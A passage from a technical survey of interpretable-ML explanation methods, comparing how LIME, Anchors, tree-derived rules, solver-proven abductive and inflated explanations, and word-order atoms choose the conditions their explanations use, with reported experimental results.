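They did this on four data sets, for the whole table and for neighbourhoods around each row. A neighbourhood contained every row within 30% of the largest distance between any two rows. On wine and breast-cancer data, where the labels are classes, they used Gini impurity, the chance that two rows drawn at random from a group, with replacement, have different labels. Trees did better on all four data sets. For the two with numeric labels, these are the numbers of leaves at which the tree's impurity fell below that of the quartile cells:

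| Data set | Leaves, whole table | Quartile cells, whole table | Leaves, neighbourhood | Quartile cells, neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 80 | 441 | 64 | 337 |
| Diabetes | 224 | 428 | 112 | 245 |

The cells here are the quartile bins before binarisation. After LIME merges the bins that do not contain the explained instance, a tree needs fewer leaves to match the resulting cells.

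The Boston data have only 506 rows, so many of the 441 occupied cells contain a single row and have a variance of 0 by definition. The tree's result is more impressive because its leaves hold about six rows each and are no more mixed than the cells. The diabetes result is less convincing because the tree has 224 leaves for 442 rows, or about two rows per leaf. Sokol and Flach also scored the trees on the rows used to fit them. A test on new rows would have been fairer, since trees can fit noise in the labels and quartiles, which ignore the labels, cannot.

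The experiment involved no classifier, so it used the true labels supplied with the data. Sokol and Flach maintain that this does not affect its validity. That is reasonable for the general claim that trees follow a pattern of labels better than quartiles do, but the numbers of leaves might be different for a model's predictions. True house prices depend partly on factors missing from the data, while a model's predictions depend only on the columns. A tree might need far fewer than 80 leaves to follow a smooth model, and more to follow one with an intricate boundary.

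Even a tree with 80 leaves is too large to read as a whole, but a reader needs only one path to understand one prediction. At least one path must have seven or more tests, because six levels of tests allow only 64 leaves.

Sokol and Flach also wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, class-aware discretisation was absent from the explainability literature, but Delaunay and colleagues had used it in Anchors in 2020, alongside an entropy option that the software already had. Several of the tree-based methods below are even older, and Sokol and Flach describe one of them in the same article. Their criticism applies better to the defaults in LIME and in Seldon's version of Anchors.

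Thresholds fitted to each instance's own neighbourhood follow the classifier more closely near that instance than shared thresholds do. But one applicant may then read "income is at most 27,400" and the next "income is at most 29,100", and an adviser cannot tell whether the classifier treats the two applicants differently or the thresholds differ only because they were fitted to different samples.

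### Atoms read off a tree

Fitting a decision tree sets its thresholds, so an explanation method can take its atoms from the fitted tree without first dividing numeric columns into intervals. The tree can also use different income thresholds for people with and without debts.

RuleFit, which Friedman and Popescu published in 2008, turns whole paths into atoms. As Sokol and Flach describe it, the method fits a random forest, extracts rules from the trees and gives them to a linear model as 0/1 inputs:

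F(x) = β₀ + β₁r₁(x) + β₂r₂(x) + …

where rⱼ(x) is 1 if x satisfies every condition of rule j. A tree with four leaves has six nodes below its root, and the path to each node gives a rule, so 100 such trees give 600 rules, some of them duplicates. The fit includes an L1 penalty, which adds the absolute sizes of the weights to the error and so sets many of them to exactly 0.

Such atoms can express combinations that LIME failed on, including the classifier that approves only people in the top quarter for both income and savings. A linear model can reproduce this classifier exactly by giving a weight of 1 to the single input "income is above 60,000 and savings are above 20,000". For an applicant with a high income and low savings, this input is 0, so the explanation does not suggest that income helped.

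The weights are harder to interpret when rules overlap. Suppose "income is above 40,000" has a weight of +0.6 and "income is above 40,000 and debt is above 10,000" has a weight of −0.6. For an applicant who satisfies both, the effects cancel. A reader who looks only at the first rule will think income counted in the applicant's favour. Sokol and Flach similarly object that a linear model treats its inputs as independent, when overlapping rules are not.

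SkopeRules, a later tool based on the same idea, drops rules that are too similar and weights the rest by their precision. Bodria and colleagues used it to explain a boosted-tree classifier on the Adult dataset. The best rule for a high income required at least a bachelor's degree. The best rule for a low income required, among other conditions, at least a fifth- or sixth-grade education, which excludes hardly anyone. The extracted rules had a precision of 0.68 when used as a classifier themselves.

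### One tree around one person

LORE (Local Rule-Based Explainer) is the method behind Guidotti and colleagues' small local trees. It explains a single prediction as follows:

1. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines candidate rows and keeps the most suitable ones, generates a set of neighbours.
2. The classifier labels the neighbours.
3. The program fits a decision tree to them.
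4. It reads the rule from the path that the explained instance follows, and the counterfactuals from paths that end in a different class.

Suppose the tree first tests income and denies the loan if it is at most 27,400. For higher incomes, it tests debt, denying the loan if debt is above 9,000 and granting it otherwise. An applicant who earns 25,000 and owes 3,000 gets the rule "income is at most 27,400, therefore deny". The counterfactual is "income is above 27,400 and debt is at most 9,000, therefore grant". Since the applicant already meets the debt condition, only income needs to change. Both statements use the income threshold of 27,400 because they come from the same tree.

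Bodria and colleagues give examples from the Adult dataset. For a 19-year-old in sales with a predicted low income, LORE returned a rule with six conditions, including "age is at most 34" and "works at most 40 hours a week". The counterfactuals included an education beyond a master's degree and a capital gain above 20,000. These two counterfactuals may describe the classifier correctly, but neither is of much practical use to a 19-year-old.

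The rule and the counterfactuals can appear to conflict, unlike in the loan example. For a 35-year-old with a predicted high income, the rule requires a capital loss of at most 1,306. Under the counterfactual, the prediction changes to low income if the loss is 436 or more. A loss of 800 satisfies both conditions, so a reader cannot tell which prediction applies, unless the counterfactual leaves out another condition that would have to change.

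*LIMEtree* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) also explains a prediction with a single surrogate tree, which predicts the probabilities of several classes at once. The tree can provide rules, counterfactuals, answers to "what if" questions, and training examples that fall in the same leaf. Because these explanations all come from one tree, they cannot contradict each other as explanations from separate surrogates for separate classes might.

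The method can reproduce the classifier exactly under certain conditions, but the experiments use images, where those conditions are easier to meet. Each atom is a segment of the picture, and switching it off blacks out that segment. With 11 segments there are 2,048 possible pictures, and a tree with enough leaves can store the classifier's output for each. In tabular data, an atom such as "income is above 27,400" doesn't specify the exact income, so even a tree with a leaf for every combination of atoms may not match the classifier exactly.

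Amoukou and Brunel's Minimal Sufficient Rules (2022) are closer to Anchors. They are if-then rules for tabular data, but the method works directly on numeric attributes and needs no bins. For the classifier with a step at 0.3, it could find the rule "x is above 0.3" without being given 0.3 as a cut. The method also extends such rules to regression models, which predict a number instead of a class.

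### Borrowing thresholds from a boosted ensemble

The trees so far are surrogates for a classifier that stays in use. A small tree can also replace the classifier if it is accurate enough. Some programs search for the best possible small tree, but numeric columns give them too many thresholds to consider. If every midpoint between two neighbouring values is a candidate, a nine-attribute data set on reoffending in the Netherlands has 53,890 candidate atoms.

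Some programs keep only the midpoints where the label changes. In the sequence NNNYNYYY, this reduces seven candidates to three. McTavish, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles*, found this too cautious and instead took their candidates from a boosted ensemble, a model that adds up many small trees, each fitted to correct the errors of those before it. Their procedure has four steps:

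1. Train the ensemble and list every threshold that its trees use.
2. Remove the threshold that contributes least to the predictions.
3. Retrain the ensemble with the remaining thresholds.
4. Repeat until performance on the training data falls, and keep the thresholds from before the fall.

The search for a single tree then uses only these thresholds. It minimises the share of training cases that the tree gets wrong plus a penalty λ for each leaf. McTavish and colleagues prove that the best tree t* in this reduced search satisfies

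error(t*) + λ × leaves(t*) ≤ error(T) + λ × leaves(t′)

where T is the original ensemble and t′ is any single tree that makes the same predictions as the reduced ensemble on the training data. Suppose the ensemble is wrong in 30% of cases, λ is 0.001 and the smallest such t′ has 40 leaves. The right side is 0.30 + 0.04 = 0.34. If t* has nine leaves, its error is at most 0.34 − 0.009 = 0.331. The guarantee is useful only if a fairly small t′ exists, and it concerns the training data, not new cases.

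In the experiments, guessing the thresholds saved more time than any other shortcut tested. The experiments used two tree-search programs on seven data sets, with at most five levels per tree. Without the guesses, every run reached the 30-minute limit or ran out of memory. Guessing made training orders of magnitude faster and changed accuracy little. When combined with another shortcut that determines when the program stops searching, it produced a seven-leaf tree for records of criminal defendants in half a second, and the tree was right in 68.9% of test cases. A nine-leaf tree took 35 seconds and was right in 69.6%.

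McTavish and colleagues found that accuracy can suffer if the ensemble is too simple or inaccurate, though this was rare. They trained their ensemble on true labels, so its thresholds may differ from those another classifier uses. Explaining an existing classifier, such as a lender's model, would require training the ensemble on that model's outputs instead.

If the classifier is a forest or a boosted ensemble, the thresholds can be read from its trees. The output cannot change between two neighbouring thresholds, so a vocabulary containing all of them loses no information about the output. However, it can contain several correct atoms for the same attribute. In an example from CRIL, a computer science laboratory in Lens, an attribute has the value 33, and either "above 20" or "above 30" is enough to fix the forest's prediction. "Above 20" is better because it covers every instance that "above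 30" covers, and more.

### 27.4 or 30?

Learned thresholds rarely fall on familiar numbers. Suppose a classifier predicts a high risk of diabetes for everyone with a body-mass index above 27.4, and the index is spread evenly from 18 to 40 among patients. Many readers would find 30 easier to use because it is the usual threshold for obesity. But an explanation that gives the threshold as 30 would describe patients between 27.4 and 30 as low-risk when the classifier labels them high-risk. These patients make up (30 − 27.4)/(40 − 18), or about 12%, of the total.

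The harm depends on which rule the reader gets:

| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| above 27.4, therefore high risk | 1.00 | 57% |
| above 30, therefore high risk | 1.00 | 45% |
| at most 27.4, therefore low risk | 1.00 | 43% |
| at most 30, therefore low risk | 0.78 | 55% |

Rounding a threshold is safe if it makes the rule narrower. For a patient with an index of 33, "above 30" is still correct but covers fewer people. For a patient at 25, "at most 30" is wrong for more than a fifth of the people it covers, so the threshold should be lowered, say to 27. For a patient at 29, neither "above 30" nor "at most 30" gives a correct rule, so the explanation has to use a less familiar number. Counterfactuals need the same caution. If the patient at 33 reads that an index of 30 or less would mean low risk and gets down to 29, the prediction will not change.

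The description-length test would not prevent the mistake. With 1,000 patients and 30 as the only candidate cut, the gain is 0.57 and the required gain is only 0.01, so the program accepts the cut. Comparing 0.57 with the 0.98 that a cut at 27.4 achieves is more informative.

Some rounding doesn't change how a threshold splits the sampled data. If the program sampled only 50 patients, neighbouring values would be about 0.4 apart. A reported cut of 27.4 may then be just the midpoint between patients at 27.2 and 27.6. A cut of 27.5 would fit the sample equally well, but 30 is outside that gap. A few more calls to the classifier with values in the gap would show whether 27.5 is close enough.

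Sokol and Flach want bins that are both uniform in their labels and meaningful to readers, and they suggest using knowledge of the field to judge whether each range corresponds to a recognisable concept. They concede that involving readers in the design is hard to automate or scale. For body-mass index, a program could report "above 27.4" and add that the usual threshold for obesity is 30. The explanation would be slightly longer, but it would correctly describe the 12% of patients who fall between the two values.

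## Point values widened to intervals: explanations with a logical guarantee

Learned thresholds can follow a classifier closely, but a program that only samples the classifier can miss exceptions to the rules it produces. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) replaces sampling with proof. The method needs the classifier itself, written as logical and arithmetic constraints. It passes these to a solver, a program that either finds values satisfying all the constraints or proves that none exist. The solver can therefore check a rule against every possible input.

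An abductive explanation is a sufficient condition whose atoms all have the form "this attribute equals this value". Together, the atoms guarantee the prediction, whatever the other attributes are. The explanation must also be minimal, so removing any atom would break the guarantee. For an applicant aged 45 with an income of 62,000, the explanation might be "age is 45 and income is 62,000, therefore grant". Such a rule has no exceptions, but it applies to almost no other applicants.

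### Freeing one attribute at a time

The search starts from the complete instance:

1. The program fixes every attribute at the instance's own value.
2. It frees one attribute, and the solver looks for an input that matches the fixed values but gets a different class.
3. If the solver proves that there is no such input, the attribute stays free. If it finds one, the program fixes the attribute again.
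4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 for each remaining attribute.

*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) illustrates this with a toy classifier of animals. The classifier has one small tree for each of seven classes and picks the class with the highest score. An animal that gives milk scores 0.36 as a mammal, and no other class can score above 0.29. For a bear, the program can therefore let every feature except milk take any value, which leaves the explanation "gives milk, therefore mammal".

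The order in which the program frees the attributes can change the result. Suppose a lender's classifier grants a loan if the applicant is at least 30 and earns at least 40,000, so it denies one to a 25-year-old who earns 30,000. Freeing age first leaves the explanation "income is 30,000", while freeing income first leaves "age is 25". Both explanations are minimal. Finding the shortest explanation is generally harder because it can take exponentially many solver calls, while the procedure above takes one per attribute.

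### One classifier, three vocabularies

The same lender's classifier shows how much the choice of atoms matters. Suppose ages are spread evenly from 18 to 78 and incomes from 0 to 100,000, independently of each other. The quartile cuts then fall at 33, 48 and 63 for age, and at 25,000, 50,000 and 75,000 for income. These are the rules for the applicant aged 45 who earns 62,000:

| Vocabulary | Rule for granting the loan | Precision | Coverage |
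|---|---|---|---|
| Exact values | age is 45, income is 62,000 | 1 | near 0 |
| Quartile bins | age is above 33 and at most 48, income is above 50,000 and at most 75,000 | 1 | 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 |
| Widened intervals | age is from 30 to 78, income is from 40,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 48/60 × 60/100 = 0.48 |

Every rule has two atoms and no exceptions, but the last one covers nearly eight times as many people as the one built from quartile bins. It covers everyone the classifier accepts, so no precise rule could be broader. The extra expressiveness doesn't make the rule longer, and the rule is easier to read because its upper limits are the ends of the scale and can be omitted.

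The quartile rule for an applicant aged 31 with the same income would have a precision of only 0.2, because the age bin includes ages on both sides of the classifier's boundary, as in the Anchors example. The widened rule is the same for both applicants.

The guarantee also makes precision independent of the input distribution D. A rule without exceptions has precision 1 in any group of applicants that includes someone it applies to. Its coverage still depends on the group, and would be lower than 0.48 among students.

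### Widening a value step by step

Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023), in *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, widen exact values into intervals. Their program starts from an abductive explanation and works through its attributes one at a time. It raises an attribute's upper limit in small steps, and at each step a solver checks that the prediction still holds for every input the rule allows. When a check fails, the program returns to the last safe value, then lowers the lower limit in the same way. The finished rule is called an inflated explanation.

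One of their examples is a classifier of student grades. The final mark is either the weighted sum 0.3 × quiz + 0.6 × exam + 0.1 × homework or the mark for an optional research project, whichever is higher. All marks run from 0 to 10, and a final mark of at least 7 but below 9 is a B. A student with 5 for the quiz, 10 for the exam, 5 for homework and 8 for the project gets a B. The abductive explanation is "quiz is 5 and project is 8". With steps of 0.2, the program widens it as follows:

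- The quiz mark can rise to 6.6. At 6.8, a student with full marks for the exam and homework would reach 9.04, which is an A.
- The quiz mark can fall to 0, because a project mark of 8 is enough for a B.
- The project mark can rise to 8.8, because 9 would give an A, and it can fall to 7.

The inflated explanation is "quiz is from 0 to 6.6 and project is from 7 to 8.8, therefore B". If all marks were spread evenly and independently, it would cover 0.66 × 0.18, or about 12% of students. Smaller steps would bring the limits closer to the true boundaries, at 6.67 and 9, but would take more solver calls. Izza and colleagues suggest binary search to reduce the number of calls.

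For a categorical attribute, the program tries adding one category at a time. In another example, a classifier labels a young driver with a red car an accident risk. The program can add "senior" to the age group but not "adult", and it can add blue, green and black to the colour but not silver or white.

Forests and boosted trees need no step size, because the program can move from one of their thresholds to the next.

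### Which attribute goes first

The order of widening makes no difference in the grade example, but it matters when attributes can compensate for one another. Suppose income and savings are each spread evenly and independently from 0 to 100, and a bank accepts customers whose income and savings add up to at least 150. One customer has 90 of each. If the program widens income first, income can fall to 60. Savings then cannot fall at all, because someone with an income of 60 needs savings of 90. The resulting rule, "income is at least 60 and savings are at least 90", covers 0.4 × 0.1, or 4% of customers. Setting both limits at 75 would cover 6.25%.

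*Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (Rocha Filho, da Rocha Neto and Rocha, 2026) presents two improvements. Onestep computes each limit directly by finding the nearest value at which the prediction can change. Twostep first widens every attribute's interval part of the way, then widens the intervals as far as possible in a second pass. If the first pass goes halfway, the bank's rule becomes "income is at least 67.5 and savings are at least 82.5", which covers 5.7%.

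They compared the two methods on 12 data sets, using linear support vector machines and small neural networks. These are some results for the networks, with the version of Twostep that goes halfway. Coverage is the average number of rows that an explanation covers, including the row being explained.

| Data set | Attributes | Rows | Rows covered, Onestep | Rows covered, Twostep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
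| Blood donors | 4 | 748 | 149.55 | 162.46 |
| Banknotes | 4 | 1,372 | 25.15 | 33.85 |
| Diabetes (Pima) | 8 | 768 | 7.42 | 8.77 |
| Glass | 9 | 214 | 1.46 | 2.27 |
| Wine | 13 | 178 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| Ionosphere | 34 | 351 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

The largest average gain in the study, 72.6%, was on the glass data, where a version that goes a quarter of the way raised the average number of rows covered from 1.46 to 2.52. On all five data sets with 13 or more attributes, the networks' explanations covered little more than the row they explained. Widening can add little coverage when an explanation has many atoms. If 20 independent intervals each contain 80% of the people, about 1% (0.8²⁰) satisfy all of them.

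Some of the lost coverage comes from the shape of the rule, because intervals describe a box and the bank's boundary is diagonal. The single atom "income plus savings is at least 150" covers 12.5% of customers, twice as many as the best box, but the reader has to add two numbers to check it. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) reports a similar contrast for a network that predicts heart attacks. The interval explanations formed rectangles, lines or even single points when plotted against some of the attributes. More flexible regions covered larger areas but had more complex formulas.

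### Sizes and running times

Izza and colleagues tested their method on 38 data sets, using random forests of 100 trees on an ordinary laptop. Widening took less than half a second for half of the data sets. The average was 7.1 seconds, but one data set made it much higher.

| Data set | Attributes | Attributes in the explanation | Seconds, exact values | Seconds, widening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
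| Banknotes | 4 | 2.2 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Adult | 12 | 5.6 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| Vowels | 13 | 7.7 | 1.28 | 28.05 |
| Sonar | 60 | 35.9 | 0.11 | 4.10 |
| Breast-cancer prognosis | 33 | 19.9 | 0.80 | 144.48 |

The times are reasonable for explaining a single decision, but some of the explanations are far too long. A sonar explanation lists 36 ranges on average, and widening them doesn't remove any. On three data sets, the program couldn't widen any values. This always happens with yes-or-no attributes, because allowing the other value would free the attribute completely, and the program has already freed every attribute it can.

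### Checking Anchors and LIME by proof

A solver can also test explanations from other methods, as Ignatiev and colleagues did with Anchors and LIME in 2019. In the toy animal classifier, Anchors explained why a pit viper is a reptile with four conditions, including no hair, no milk and no fins. A toad in the same data meets all four, but the classifier labels it an amphibian. The solver's repaired rule has six conditions: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail.

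The main experiment used boosted trees on five data sets. For each distinct row, the solver searched the whole input space for a counterexample, an input that satisfies the explanation but gets a different prediction. Length is the average number of attributes in an Anchors rule, before and after the solver repaired or shortened it.

| Data set | Anchors with a counterexample | LIME with a counterexample | Length, Anchors | Length, after the solver |
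|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 80.5% | 61.3% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Loans | 3.0% | 24.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Re-arrest after prison | 99.4% | 94.1% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| Criminal defendants | 84.4% | 71.9% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German credit | 99.7% | 85.3% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

A rule fails this test if it has a single exception anywhere, so these figures are not error rates in the usual sense. Anchors allows exceptions for up to 5% of the inputs it samples. The 99.7% for German credit therefore shows that nearly every rule has at least one exception, not that exceptions are common. The test is even less natural for LIME, which produces weights rather than rules. Ignatiev and colleagues took as many of LIME's most important attributes as there were in an abductive explanation and treated them as a rule.

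Widening a value adds no atoms to a rule, but guaranteeing that there are no exceptions took about seven more attributes per rule on the German data. A reader might reasonably prefer a two-condition rule that nearly always holds to a nine-condition rule that has no exceptions.

A fairer test of Anchors would measure how often its rules fail. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) does this for single trees, where a program can calculate a rule's precision exactly. It found that Anchors, at its default precision floor of 0.95, did not produce rules that were both precise and short, whether it sampled from the data or uniformly. The rules often included attributes that the tree had not tested when classifying the instance.

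### The cost of proof for larger models

The solver needs a complete description of the classifier, so the method cannot explain a system that the user can only query. With one, proof need not be slower than sampling. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, computed an abductive explanation for boosted trees in 0.08 seconds on average, compared with 0.35 for Anchors. For neural networks with at most 64 neurons per layer, the times were 0.2 and 11.4 seconds, but networks become much harder for a solver as they grow.

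One remedy is to prove the explanation on a simpler network. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) merges neurons and replaces exact values with ranges wide enough to include every value the original neurons could produce. In a small example with two attributes fixed, one class scores between 12 and 28 and the other between 31 and 59. The ranges don't overlap, so the two attributes force the prediction in the original network as well. An explanation found this way may contain unnecessary attributes, so the method gradually restores detail to the network until it can guarantee that the explanation is minimal.

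*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) also uses bounds on the network's outputs to discard irrelevant attributes, but without having to choose an order in which to consider them. On medium-sized and large networks, the paper reports shorter explanations and running times than an earlier method, VERIX+. The explanations are minimal only with respect to the bounds, so a shorter one may exist, and the paper provides a way to estimate how much shorter it could be.

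### Guarantees for people who cannot exist

The rule "gives milk, therefore mammal" holds even for an animal that gives milk and has feathers. Covering this case requires no extra attributes, but often an explanation needs more attributes just to rule out inputs that never occur. For example, every husband in the Adult data is married. Unless the solver is given this fact, it may treat an unmarried husband as a counterexample, and the explanation then has to include marital status as well as "husband".

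Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues extract such regularities from the training data as if-then rules and add them to the solver's constraints. On Adult, the average length of the shortest explanations fell from 7.5 to 3.0 attributes for a neural network and from 5.0 to 2.8 for boosted trees. The constraints also rule out many counterexamples to the other methods' explanations. The table gives the percentage of explanations that passed the exact test, averaged over 62 versions of 24 data sets. A decision list is a classifier that applies if-then rules in order.

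| Method | Decision lists, all inputs | Boosted trees, all inputs | Networks, all inputs | Decision lists, constrained | Boosted trees, constrained | Networks, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 6 | 38 | 8 | 31 | 61 | 48 |
| SHAP | 49 | 73 | 59 | 92 | 94 | 95 |
| Anchors | 24 | 14 | 7 | 74 | 73 | 70 |

Most of Anchors' failures thus depended on combinations that do not occur in the training data. SHAP's figures are high partly because the test kept every attribute whose weight supported the prediction, which made the rules longer, and longer rules have fewer exceptions. Most of the passing explanations from all three methods contained attributes that the solver could remove.

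The guarantee now depends on the extracted rules and does not cover a person who breaks one. On average, a rule held for about 99% of new cases, but each data set had around 2,000 rules, so a real person may well break at least one. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues therefore identify which rules each explanation relied on, so that a reader can reject an explanation that depends on "every husband is married".

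*Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) also considers checking an explanation only against the rows of a data set. This version works for a classifier that the user can only query, takes time proportional to the number of rows and may give shorter explanations. However, it does not guarantee that an explanation holds for inputs outside the data set, so the explanation may fail for a new applicant.

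## Word order, absence and whole sentences as atoms

Even a rule proven exact can express only what its atoms describe. In the restaurant review from Lopardo and colleagues, "not" modifies "bad", but the rule "great, not, bad, fine" requires only that all four words appear. It therefore also predicts "positive" for the review "Prices are fine, but the food is not great and the service is bad". The vocabulary also has no atoms for the absence of a word or for a whole sentence.

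### Position and order

An LSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads text word by word, correctly labelled "He never fails in any exam" positive and "He never attends any lecture, so he fails in any exam" negative. Anchors explained both predictions with the same rule, "never, fails". *ReX* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) uses this pair to introduce a framework that adds position and order to LIME, Anchors and SHAP without changing how they search for rules or fit weights.

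Write zᵢ for the i-th word of a text z. The new atoms are:

position atom: zᵢ = v for some i such that i ∘ d

order atom: zᵢ = v and zⱼ = w for some i and j such that (j − i) ∘ d

Here v and w are words from the explained text, d is a whole number and ∘ is one of =, <, >, ≤ and ≥. The rule for the first sentence now requires "fails" to come directly after "never" (j − i = 1), while the rule for the second requires "fails" to come at least two places after it (j − i ≥ 2).

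A position atom, which holds when the word "only" comes second or later in a sentence, explains the negative prediction for "He could solve only the problem". "Only he could solve the problem" does not satisfy this atom, and Liu and Zhang describe such sentences as neutral or positive.

Order atoms can also correct misleading weights in LIME. Plain LIME explained a positive prediction for "Bob is not a bad boy" by giving "not" a weight of +0.49 and "bad" +0.23, which suggests that "bad" is a positive word. With ReX, the atom "'not' comes before 'bad'" has a weight of +0.45, while "not" and "bad" on their own have −0.16 and −0.11. The three weights add up to +0.18 in the original order. If the two words are reversed, the order atom no longer applies and the total is −0.27.

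Liu and Zhang allow at most two words per order atom, because pairs are usually informative enough and people struggle with more complicated relations. Even so, the definitions give a 20-word sentence 2,000 position atoms and 38,950 order atoms, in addition to its 20 word-presence atoms. For text, Liu and Zhang therefore consider only pairs of words at most five places apart in the original sentence, and only small distances and shifts. That leaves 950 position atoms and 4,675 order atoms, many of them duplicates, since "more than 3" and "at least 4" are the same condition. A surrogate fitted to LIME's usual 5,000 samples would still have more weights than samples, so the ridge penalty would largely determine how weight is divided among overlapping atoms.

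### Perturbations that move words

The usual perturbations only delete words, so they cannot test an atom about word order. If "not" comes before "good" in the original text, it still does in every perturbed text that keeps both words. The atom "'not' comes before 'good'" then always has the same value as "both words are present", so a surrogate fitted to these texts cannot separate their effects.

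ReX creates its perturbations in three steps. It replaces some words with others that BERT, a widely used transformer, predicts for the same context. It then deletes some words, and finally swaps two of those that remain. This is how deletions and swaps affect the atoms for "service is not always good":

| Text | Both words present | "not" before "good" | "good" directly after "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
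| service is not always good | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| service is not good | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| service is good always not | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| service is always good | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Swapping "not" and "good" tests whether their order matters or only their joint presence, and deleting "always" tests whether it matters that they are adjacent. But nobody writes "service is good always not", so the objection to LIME's fragments is at least as strong here. In a 2022 draft, Liu and Zhang swapped only neighbouring words. They decided against shuffling the whole text because sampling would take longer and a simple explanation would fit such varied texts poorly. The published definition allows any two words to be swapped, and the paper lists realistic perturbations as an unsolved problem.

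### How much order atoms help

Liu and Zhang explained five sentiment classifiers on 1,821 test sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which is drawn from film reviews. They also explained a network that detects anomalies in heart traces, using nine anomalous traces. Fidelity and coverage in this table are percentages of perturbed inputs.

| Classifier | Coverage, Anchors | Coverage, Anchors with ReX | Fidelity, LIME | Fidelity, LIME with ReX |
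|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1.9 | 10.8 | 58.5 | 75.1 |
| BERT | 2.5 | 12.1 | 55.8 | 68.2 |
| T5 | 1.3 | 11.8 | 66.7 | 87.0 |
| GPT-2 | 8.1 | 10.3 | 51.5 | 69.0 |
| Llama 2 | 1.8 | 10.4 | 54.4 | 62.7 |
| Heart traces | 4.6 | 8.7 | 62.3 | 80.1 |

The rules' precision hardly changed. SHAP with ReX had 83.8% fidelity on BERT, compared with 60.8% for DecompX, which uses BERT's internal calculations.

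Some of this improvement probably comes from a weak baseline. In these experiments, a plain atom is true only if the i-th word of the new text matches the i-th word of the original. Deleting the first word moves all the others forward by one place, which can make every atom false. LIME's ordinary text atoms don't depend on position. If the published comparison scored plain explanations on shortened texts, as the 2022 draft did, ReX gained partly by restoring ordinary word presence, because "'bad' is the first word or a later one" just means that "bad" occurs. Liu and Zhang tested position and order atoms separately in LIME. Each kind improved fidelity, and using both improved it more. But only a comparison with ordinary word-presence atoms would show how much of the gain comes from order.

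The extra computation ReX requires depends on the classifier. LIME's time rose from 0.15 to 3.98 seconds for the LSTM, but only from 240 to 242 seconds for Llama 2, where running the model takes most of the time. Anchors' time on Llama 2 fell from 613 to 277 seconds.

Nineteen computer science undergraduates then tried to predict the LSTM's output. They had studied machine learning but had never used explanation methods. Each of five tests showed a sentence, the LSTM's prediction for it and the rules from Anchors with and without ReX, followed by ten new sentences. The students could answer "I don't know".

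| Rules | Cases answered | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 43.9% | 48.3% |
| Anchors with ReX | 68.8% | 87.3% |

With plain rules, the students' answers were about as reliable as coin tosses. In one test only 18.1% were correct, so the rule must have misled people. The 2022 draft gives a likely reason. In 24.8% of all answers, students applied a plain rule to a sentence where they should have answered "I don't know", because the rule covered only sentences of the original length. Nothing in a rule like "never, fails" shows readers that restriction.

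The test favored order atoms because ReX's own perturbations supplied the new sentences, and it used only five original sentences. The paper writes its rules in a form like "Pos(fails) − Pos(never) = 1", which a computer science student can read easily, but most other readers would need a plain wording such as "'fails' comes directly after 'never'".

### Words that are missing

An absence atom is true when a given word does not occur, so an explanation of "good soup" could mention the missing "not". However, "This is a good book" has only five word-presence atoms, while a dictionary of 20,000 words would give it 19,995 absence atoms and nearly 200 million pairs of them. All are true of the sentence, but almost all are irrelevant to the prediction. Anchors would have to sample each candidate to find out which ones matter.

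When Delaunay and colleagues extended Anchors in 2020, they limited the candidates for absence atoms to the words that most often occur next to the text's own words in the collection, excluding stop words (very common words such as "the"). For "This is a good book", the candidates might include "interesting" and "scientific". Delaunay and colleagues also capped the number of absence atoms, with a limit of 20 in the experiments.

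Excluding stop words needs care because many standard lists include "not". With such a list, the program could never find the rule "'good' is present and 'not' is absent". The program can also miss a rare word that would reverse the prediction, if that word seldom occurs beside the text's own words.

To test absence, a program has to add words. The vector for "This is a good book" initially has five ones for the words in the sentence and up to 20 zeros for candidate words to add. Each perturbation keeps the five words and adds some of the candidates by changing their zeros to ones. The experiments used classifiers that only count words, so the position of the added words did not matter. It would matter for a transformer, and a badly placed word could make the text ungrammatical.

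Delaunay and colleagues compared this approach with the two usual ones, which replace a switched-off word with a similar word or a placeholder. They explained the classifications of ten film reviews and ten tweets. For each tweet, the classifier predicts one of 20 emojis. The table averages their results over four classifiers. F1 again combines precision with normalised coverage, and length is the number of conditions in a rule.

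| Perturbation | F1, tweets | F1, reviews | Length, tweets | Length, reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace with a similar word | 0.65 | 0.42 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| Replace with a placeholder | 0.36 | 1.00 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| Add absent words | 0.91 | 0.88 | 7.2 | 3.4 |

Absence atoms gave by far the best scores on tweets, but their rules had about seven conditions. On film reviews, placeholders scored higher and absence atoms gave shorter rules. Ten texts per collection is a small sample, and the scores may not be directly comparable, because Delaunay and colleagues define precision and coverage on the perturbations and the three methods produce very different perturbations. Adding words to a tweet may change a classifier's prediction less often than removing them.

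For a tweet saying that it was worth getting caught in the evening's downpour, the rule was "'downpour' is present and 'caring' is absent", which suggests that adding "caring" might have led to a different emoji. But if every perturbation keeps the tweet's own words, we can't tell from the samples whether "downpour" matters. Delaunay and colleagues left for later work a version that both adds and removes words. Absence atoms also take more effort to check. A reader looking for "downpour" can stop at the first occurrence, but has to read the whole text to confirm that "caring" is missing.

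### Deleting a sentence instead of words

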